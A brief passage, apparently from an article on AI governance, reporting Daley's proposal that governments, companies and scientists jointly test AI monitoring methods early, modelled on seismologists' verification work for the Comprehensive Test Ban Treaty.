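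Daley also wants governments, companies and independent scientists to test monitoring methods together before their negotiating positions become fixed, as seismologists did for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. For AI, Daley proposes much shorter rounds of testing, which could begin as national or unofficial exercises without waiting for a treaty.
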